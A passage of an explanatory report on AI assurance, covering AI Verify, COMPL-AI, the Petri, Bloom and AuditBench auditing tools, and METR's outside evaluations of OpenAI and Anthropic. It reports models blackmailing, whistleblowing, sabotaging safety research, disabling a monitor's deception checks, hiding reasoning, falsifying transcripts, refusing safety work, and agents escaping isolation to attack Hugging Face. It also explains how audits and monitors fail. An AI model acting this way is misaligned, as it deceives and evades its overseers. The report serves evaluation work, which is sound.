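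The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports that by May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors. That total matches the pilot's 17 plus the 13 in the latest group. The latest group included a chatbot offering emotional support to children and another giving clinical guidance to junior doctors.

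Participants in the pilot had also asked for a way to identify competent testers, and Singapore announced an accreditation programme in May 2026. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the pilot. Accreditation covers specific kinds of testing and lasts a year. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says firms pay no fee and may be introduced to customers.

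Accreditation is evidence that a testing firm is competent, but the foundation warns that it does not guarantee the safety of the systems the firm tests. It may be weaker evidence that the firm is independent. The criteria the foundation published before the launch cover technical skill, track record, finances, operations and a commitment to do business in Singapore, but not the firm's relationship with the clients that pay it. However, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said at the foundation's May event that accreditation would let firms prove their independence as well as their competence.

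Two accredited testers could still reach different results on the same application. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare.

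### How many companies use it

The AI Verify Foundation had about 200 member organisations in 2025, according to its *What's next?*, but an organisation can join without ever running a test, so membership does not measure adoption. Neither IMDA nor the foundation appears to publish counts of downloads or completed reports, and it is unclear how many companies have made their reports public. The sandbox's 30 applications are better evidence of use, but they came through a government programme that matched some companies with testers, so they do not show how many companies chose to run AI Verify on their own.

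As in New York, a customer can learn very little from a missing report, because the company might never have run AI Verify or might have shared a good report privately with one buyer. Singapore has made proof cheaper but has not given buyers a reason to treat a missing report as a bad sign.

### COMPL-AI and the EU AI Act

LatticeFlow AI, one of the testing firms in the pilot, also worked with the university ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT to build COMPL-AI, a free set of tests for language models. The tests are based on the European Union's AI Act, a binding law that requires, for example, "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness but does not specify a test or a pass mark.

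*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) starts from six ethical principles in the Act, derives technical requirements from the Act's articles, and assigns benchmarks to each requirement. For example, one article requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. The benchmark for this duty has 74 scenarios with yes-or-no questions, some deliberately misleading, in which the model must deny being human. The model's score is the share of scenarios in which it does. Every other benchmark also produces a score between 0 and 1, and the software averages these scores by requirement, then by principle, and then overall.

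The averages can hide a complete failure on one requirement. Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.73 for capabilities, 0.87 for interpretability and 1.00 for disclosing that it was an AI, but 0 for traceability because it put no machine-readable mark on its text. Its transparency average of 0.65 looks mediocre overall and doesn't reveal the missing safeguard. Guldimann and colleagues weight the requirements equally because the Act does not rank them, but a company can't normally excuse a breach of one legal duty by doing well on another. They acknowledge that their scores can't establish compliance until official standards exist.

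They tested 12 models, nine of them open, and newer models have since overtaken them all. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo highest. The models were generally weak on fairness, where none scored above 0.63, and smaller models tended to be less robust. Results varied more on the disclosure test, where Yi-34B denied being human in only about 36% of the scenarios and three models did so in all of them. None of the 12 had a built-in watermark, so all scored 0 for traceability.

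For several duties, the researchers had no test they could rely on:

| Requirement | Problem |
|---|---|
| Explaining a model's outputs | No adequate tool existed |
| Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) | No clear technical definition or benchmark existed |
| Suitability of training data | The developers had not released the data |
| Protection of personal data | The benchmark detected no memorised data in any model, so all scored 1 |
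| Avoiding copyright infringement | The benchmark checked only for certain popular books, and almost every model scored near 1 |

The near-perfect scores for privacy and copyright are the most misleading, because a reader could easily take them for good news. The researchers did not have the training data, so they had to guess which books or personal details a model might have memorised. Better software would only partly solve this problem, because developers would also need to disclose more. Guldimann and colleagues also concluded that no popular model met even the Act's non-technical requirements, mainly because developers had revealed too little about their training data and methods.

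European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed COMPL-AI on its release, The Recursive reported, but the software has no official standing. Its results are easier to check than an AI Verify report because anyone with access to a model can download the benchmarks and rerun them. A developer that published a false score would therefore risk exposure. However, questions from public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, inflating its scores.

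That problem is one reason the makers are rebuilding the software. The second version runs on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and is still in progress, according to the project's code page, *COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI. The makers warn that scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark, partly because the new version grades a model's written answer where the old one sometimes used the probabilities the model gave to each option. They also plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The page listed 27 benchmarks, nine of which measured general capabilities. None of the 27 tested for watermarks, copyright infringement or leaks of personal data.

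## AI agents that test other AI models

A benchmark suite such as COMPL-AI uses the same fixed questions for every model, so it can only reveal problems that its makers anticipated. The questions also become less useful over time, because they leak into training data or because, as Anthropic warns, models improve until a test no longer measures anything of interest. Automated behavioural audits are meant to reduce both problems by having one AI model improvise a test of another. In October 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits.

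### How Petri runs an audit

A Petri user starts by describing a situation in ordinary language, in what is called a seed instruction. A researcher testing whether a model would resort to blackmail to protect its goals might write a seed instruction that puts the model, known as the target, in charge of monitoring email at a fictional company. Without Petri, the researcher would have to write the emails, build the software around them, run the models and read the results.

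In Petri, a second model, the auditor, does most of that work. It writes the target's opening instructions, invents tools for the target to use and plays the people who send the target messages. When the target uses a tool, for example to search an inbox, the auditor makes up the result. If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It explains each score in writing and cites particular messages. People can then read the most worrying transcripts.

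Rewinding makes the results harder to report. Suppose the target says that it seems to be in a test, the auditor rewinds the conversation, and the target does not say so the second time. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measure such cases in three ways. The remark counts as 1 if they check every branch of the conversation, 0 if they check only the last branch, and 0.5 if they average the two branches. A developer could report whichever figure looks best without altering any data.

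A full audit takes little labour. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool, says in its *Inspect Petri* documentation that running all 170 or so built-in seeds typically takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", meaning the fees that developers charge for access to their models. The documentation gives no dollar figure. The auditor usually processes the most text because it rereads the whole conversation at every turn.

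Outsiders can also run Petri without the developer's permission on any model they can pay to use. A developer with a public model therefore can't avoid scrutiny by never commissioning a test, as employers in New York and companies in Singapore could. However, Meridian Labs warns that AI companies may block accounts that send too many harmful requests.

### The first study

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. On the overall score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the models ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, while GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models did worst. Anthropic made Petri and has an interest in its own model doing well, but anyone can download the tool and repeat the comparison. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested,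 which makes its score harder to interpret.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute value of a score depends on how many of the seeds could provoke the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. A score of 0.15 therefore doesn't mean that a model misbehaves 15% of the time. Adding more blackmail scenarios could raise the average score of every model prone to blackmail, without any change in the models. For this reason, Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends scoring models by the same rules and focusing on the differences between their scores.

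In one set of scenarios, the model being tested worked as an agent inside a fictional organisation and had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing lay deep in the files. Several models tried to report it to outsiders on their own initiative, and they did so more often when their instructions gave them broad freedom to act or when the organisation's leaders were complicit. Anthropic tested these factors by removing them one at a time. GPT-5's whistleblowing score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05 when its instructions no longer gave it broad freedom to act.

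Some models also raised the alarm over acts that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm. These false alarms make the whistleblowing score harder to interpret, because a high score could come from a model that recognises serious fraud or from one that reacts to anything written like a scandal. Distinguishing the two required a further experiment.

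### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri looks broadly for problems, so it is poorly suited to measuring how common any one of them is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for that purpose. A researcher specifies one behaviour, and a model works out what would count as an example and writes many scenarios that might provoke it. Another model acts out the scenarios with the target, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Bloom's main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviours and report that designing and running the tests took only a few days.

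The reliability of the result depends on how accurately the judge model scores transcripts. Gupta and colleagues checked this by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that it put the transcripts in the same order as the people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. These are good results, but 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the true figure for Opus 4.1 could plausibly lie between about 0.75 and 0.92. The researchers also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, but did not do the same for the other judges.

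In a second check, the researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, and Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from the originals. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found the original model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so Bloom's result was probably correct.

The results also depended on which model acted out the scenarios. One altered model became peppier as a conversation went on. It scored about six points higher than the original when other models ran the conversations, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. Someone who used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the behaviour was barely there.

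### Finding a planted flaw

If Petri finds no deception in a real model, there may be none, or Petri may have missed it. Researchers therefore test auditors by planting a flaw in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran such an "auditing game" in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four human teams found the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people could not play again to improve the estimate, because they now knew the answer.

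AI agents can audit a model repeatedly, starting afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers asked an agent to find a model's hidden objective. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for inspecting the model's internal workings. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Pooling helps only if a person or program can tell the right finding from the wrong ones. The researchers had developed the agent on this same task, so both figures may overstate its ability.

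AuditBench uses 56 models instead of a single puzzle. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, including a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to disclose it, which gives four versions of each. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten suspected behaviours, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right.

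| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri's standard seeds | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Extra information made the agents perform worse in two of these cases. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used their questions to follow up Petri's suspicions. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours. The honesty tool led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time pursuing these.

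In one of the successes, a model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally, so an agent saw nothing unusual unless it claimed to work at Anthropic. One of the better tools had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim, saw the difference, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

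The gains mostly disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and undergone the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge in training, and nobody knows which of the 56 models a dangerous future system would most resemble.

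### A person working with the software

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested people and software together. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, stopped the crashes by making the functions that detect deception return nothing. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who audits models before real releases had two hours to study its reports, and he identified all five models correctly.

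The software's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The software had usually recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3, for example, the overall average is about 3.07, too close to 3 to stand out. The researcher succeeded by opening the transcripts with the highest scores.

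This is good evidence for having software search and a person read what it finds. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would catch a real saboteur, because the researchers had not trained these models to hide. Treutlein and colleagues also note that if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models do, all three saboteurs would have stood out and the software would have succeeded alone.

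### Petri's new maintainer and government use

Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that, as Anthropic puts it, others will see the results as "neutral and credible". The third version incorporates Bloom, and Meridian Labs maintains it with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Each user still chooses what to measure with Petri. *Shallow Beliefs*, a 2026 study, used only 101 of its 173 seeds and 8 of its 38 scores, partly because other scores measure things like how funny a model is. The study lists these choices, which readers need to compare it with other studies that used Petri.

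AISI has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Souly and colleagues had three of Anthropic's Claude models and one OpenAI model play a research assistant inside an AI company. They found no sabotage. The researchers read a subset of the transcripts that a judge model had flagged, and all of those they read were false alarms. Two of the Claude models often refused to help, for example with research that would reduce a model's autonomy.

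In a later round, Kirk, Souly and colleagues again found no unprompted sabotage in four newer Claude models (*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*). They then added a harder test that placed each model partway through a task where its earlier actions had apparently begun to undermine the research. This test revealed behavior that the first had missed. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match what it told the user.

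### Evaluation awareness

All of these results apply to real use only if a model behaves there as it does in tests. A model that can tell it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently. Researchers measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions unprompted that it might be in a test, or by showing it transcripts and asking which came from tests.

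In the first AISI study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. Kirk and colleagues report notably elevated awareness in Opus 4.7 Preview, so the decline hasn't continued in newer models. Opus 4.7 Preview was also the only model that never continued the sabotage, which could reflect good behaviour, caution because it suspected it was being observed, or both.

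Counting remarks gives a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Results from the second method depended heavily on the task. Souly and colleagues built a more realistic setting by studying how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, communicates with the company's servers. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in this setting, the best model distinguished the results from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable, since few models yet do such high-stakes work. In their view, the test remains a fair guide if a model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use.

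Anthropic tried to make Petri more realistic by rewriting the seeds to include more background and adding a program that has the auditor redo implausible messages before the target sees them. These changes cut the rate of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Better scores after such changes don't necessarily mean better behaviour, though. Some models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that this was probably because the temptations had become so subtle that the models missed them.

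Using real materials improves a test's realism more than careful writing does. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. In tests of whether models cheat on coding tasks, their "realism win rate", which measures how well Petri's transcripts pass for real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the older tests. But developers hold many of these materials, and outsiders may have to ask for them, so Petri's more realistic tests are less independent of developers.

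### Judges with the same blind spots

AISI's first study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for every target, including Sonnet 4.5 itself. If a model doesn't detect that some kind of answer is misleading, a judge from the same family may miss it too. AISI had people check the flagged transcripts, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch cases the judge missed. Having people also check a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help find those cases.

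Anthropic responded in the second version by using judge models from three companies (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) and auditor models from two. This reduces the risk of favouritism but does less to prevent errors that all the judges share, which are quite possible if the companies train their models on similar text.

Safety training in the auditor can also weaken a test. *ANCHOR* (2026), which proposes a way to test agents for deliberate misuse, argues that existing auditor models either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw out harmful acts, and that estimates of catastrophic risk are therefore too low. Judge models may also refuse to score a transcript. Petri now records a blank score when this happens, according to Meridian Labs' version history; previously, the refusal crashed the test. If judges refuse mostly on the worst transcripts, an average that leaves out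 the blanks will make the tested model look better than it is.

### Training against a public test

Petri's seeds and scoring rules are public, so a developer can keep training a model until its scores improve. Such training can be honest, since a developer who finds that its model flatters users ought to fix it. Anthropic has had Claude train other models, without human direction, to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures. But once a developer has trained against a test, a good score is weaker evidence about situations the test doesn't cover.

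Because Petri's auditor improvises, a developer can't train a model to memorise the right answers as it could with a fixed benchmark, but it can still train the model on the same roughly 170 situations. A better safeguard is to write some tests only after training has finished. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests were written after training, and to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

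Outside testers can go further and keep their own seeds secret. They could commit to the seeds by publishing a digest before the test, then release the seeds afterward. But the seeds are hard to keep secret for long. When a tester reaches a model through the developer's servers, the developer receives every message the auditor sends and can work out what the seeds were about. A private seed is therefore most useful the first time someone runs it.

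## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders who run Petri see only a model's replies. They need the developer's permission to read its internal records, examine unreleased models or ask its staff to explain a decision. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave inside access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models. METR published its findings and the terms it worked under, which show what an outsider gains from inside access and what the developer still controls.

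### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI asked outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour while its own investigation continued. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who worked for METR under contract. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice. On 5 and 6 August they ran more experiments and asked how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them. They told OpenAI that this set of records was incomplete, and returned on 15 and 16 August for a fuller one.

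The extra visits improved the findings. At first, the investigators thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They did not learn until the third visit that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the activity. If the investigation had lasted only two days, they might well have published the mistake.

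The team had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Three people working 12 hours a day for the six days would have had ten minutes for each transcript and no time for the messages. The transcripts were also extremely long, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, which would be about $300 per transcript if all of it had been spent on the transcripts.

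This third-party audit therefore relied heavily on automated checks, which had the usual problems of validity. The program that sorted messages by topic was so bad at distinguishing two kinds of cheating that the team merged the two categories. OpenAI's data also missed a small fraction of the activity, and the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated, though only on a small scale. That figure can include only the falsification that the team detected. Auditors usually worry about tampering by the company rather than by the systems under investigation.

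OpenAI also set the scope. It chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators answered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The findings therefore can't show whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner or whether its remedies will work. OpenAI's own report drew on METR's work, so a reader could easily assume that the investigators had endorsed it, but they did not see it before it was published or check its claims.

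OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed the team to publish 30, and the team paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except as noted in its report. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the team changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

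METR acknowledges in a footnote that this process affected its drafting. It relies on strong working relationships with companies, and the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims. Few auditors would admit this, and the admission makes the factual findings easier to believe. But readers can't tell which passages the investigators softened, so they should give less weight to the report's tone, including its praise for OpenAI's openness.

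### A review on paper

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document, in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog post, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating at "low" for the risk from automated research and development, which is that AI will speed up AI research so much that safeguards can't keep pace. It was less confident in that rating because its models had begun to reach the top scores on the relevant tests. METR reviewed both parts of the report, on very different terms.

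*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the first part. The review, dated 20 October, drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers kept all their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

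Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version of the report contained examples Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

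Reading one unredacted document was therefore enough to change an outsider's view. It also let the reviewers judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence. But they had no way to find evidence the company had overlooked or had also left out of the internal version.

The veto is a problem even though Anthropic did not use it, because if a developer blocks a review, the public may never learn that the review existed. Still, the publication of such a critical review is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't using its veto to block reviews.

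### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR examined automated research much more closely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. That is about 28 person-weeks, compared with 18 person-days at OpenAI's offices. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

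METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but said this was substantially uncertain.

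These figures depend on many more choices than an impact ratio does, and another competent team might have reached different ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the main conclusion to "most" of the METR staff who worked on it, so the team may not have been unanimous.

The access also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. The public Risk Report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less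 than two".

The public statement was defensible as a best guess but incomplete, because it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company felt. This omission mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

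### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic did not stop METR from sharing its broadest conclusions about risk. But it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at one company could help another do the same. But a company that simply preferred not to publish the details could give the same reason.

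METR had explained its approach to transparency in a post dated 14 October. It may disclose whether a developer used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

These rules help with completeness because readers learn that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. They also give the developer a small reason not to redact, since redactions can attract attention. Both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa mentioned them in their headlines. But readers can't assume the worst about the missing evidence, as the buyers in Milgrom's model would, because a company would also want to hide good results that competitors could use.

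Even if METR is honest, readers still have to trust its judgement on ambiguous evidence that they can't see. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

Cotra, one of the OpenAI investigators, had argued against relying on that kind of trust in a September piece, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says that as far as possible they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra thinks the OpenAI report came fairly close to that standard because a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as Cotra could, although the team did not publish its code or the prompts it gave to its AI agents. The November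 assessment falls well short of that standard, even though the evaluators had greater access.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, 20 October | Anthropic, 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Transcripts, agents' messages, staff's answers | Internal risk report | Internal risk report, company data, about 15 interviews |
| Developer's control over publication | Could redact non-public information | Could redact or veto | Could redact non-public information |
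| What the developer removed | Some figures and verbatim reasoning | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Three engagements are too few to establish a pattern, but developers will probably want to redact more as evaluators get deeper access, because the evaluators will learn more that competitors would want to know. Greater access can therefore make the conclusions more accurate but harder for anyone else to check.

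### Access like an employee's

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". By then, the eleven-week November assessment had been running for nine weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto publication of their findings, which removes the main weakness in the terms of the 20 October review. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

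Anthropic wants evaluators to see the safety information that it isn't willing to publish, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. In September, its chief executive publicly committed the company to stronger outside assessment. The company has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

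### The four AI Assurance Levels

"Independent evaluation" can mean anything from reading one document to spending months inside a company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels to help readers judge how much confidence an evaluation deserves. Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of leading AI companies, and three of the paper's many co-authors worked at METR, so some of them have a stake in how the field develops.

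| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all leading AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
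| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems and processes | More confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | Confidence that the company has not materially deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

By these descriptions, the OpenAI investigation looks like AAL-1. The investigators saw much raw material, but OpenAI chose the period and supplied the data. The 20 October review offers less assurance because the reviewers tested nothing themselves. The eleven weeks at Anthropic come closer to AAL-2 in depth but not in breadth. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, but METR spent most of its time on a single question.

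More time doesn't automatically raise the level, because even a long visit may not uncover what a company wants to hide. Suppose 1% of a company's staff know about a concealed problem. Interviews with 15 randomly chosen employees have only about a 14% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁵), and that person would still have to mention it. Evaluators can improve the odds by choosing people whose jobs are close to the question, but they depend partly on the company to identify them.

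The paper also suggests ways to handle material that is too sensitive to share widely. A few members of the audit team could read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. The AI agents used in the OpenAI investigation were often unreliable, which is a reason for caution about the second option. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. That could partly solve the problem with the November assessment, because a regulator with enough expertise could read the full report and check METR's judgement without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

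### Money and working relationships

METR is funded by donations, so it avoids most of the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. It has a policy of disclosing any conflict it can't remove. In August 2026, METR reported new funding commitments of about $71 million over six months.

METR accepts free credits, but the $400,000 in credits it used at OpenAI is less than 1% of those commitments, so it could probably have paid for them itself. It could not have bought permission to enter the building. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement more easily than the operational one.

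Personal ties are harder to measure. METR's staff now share offices with the people whose work they assess, and trade coverage such as *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) has raised questions about independent oversight. People who eat lunch together may become slower to suspect each other, even if no money changes hands. But working among the staff is also one of the best ways to hear about problems that nobody wrote down.

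The best evidence of METR's independence is its record of published criticism. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) said the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. It objected that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models was weak evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. The October and November reviews were also critical, and Anthropic kept widening METR's access.

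But METR agreed in both of those later reviews that the risk was low. A finding that a developer should withdraw a profitable model would test the relationship much more. METR's admission about the OpenAI report suggests that the relationship can affect at least the wording of METR's reports.

Other evaluators may have closer commercial ties. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the models. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

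Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Too few evaluators

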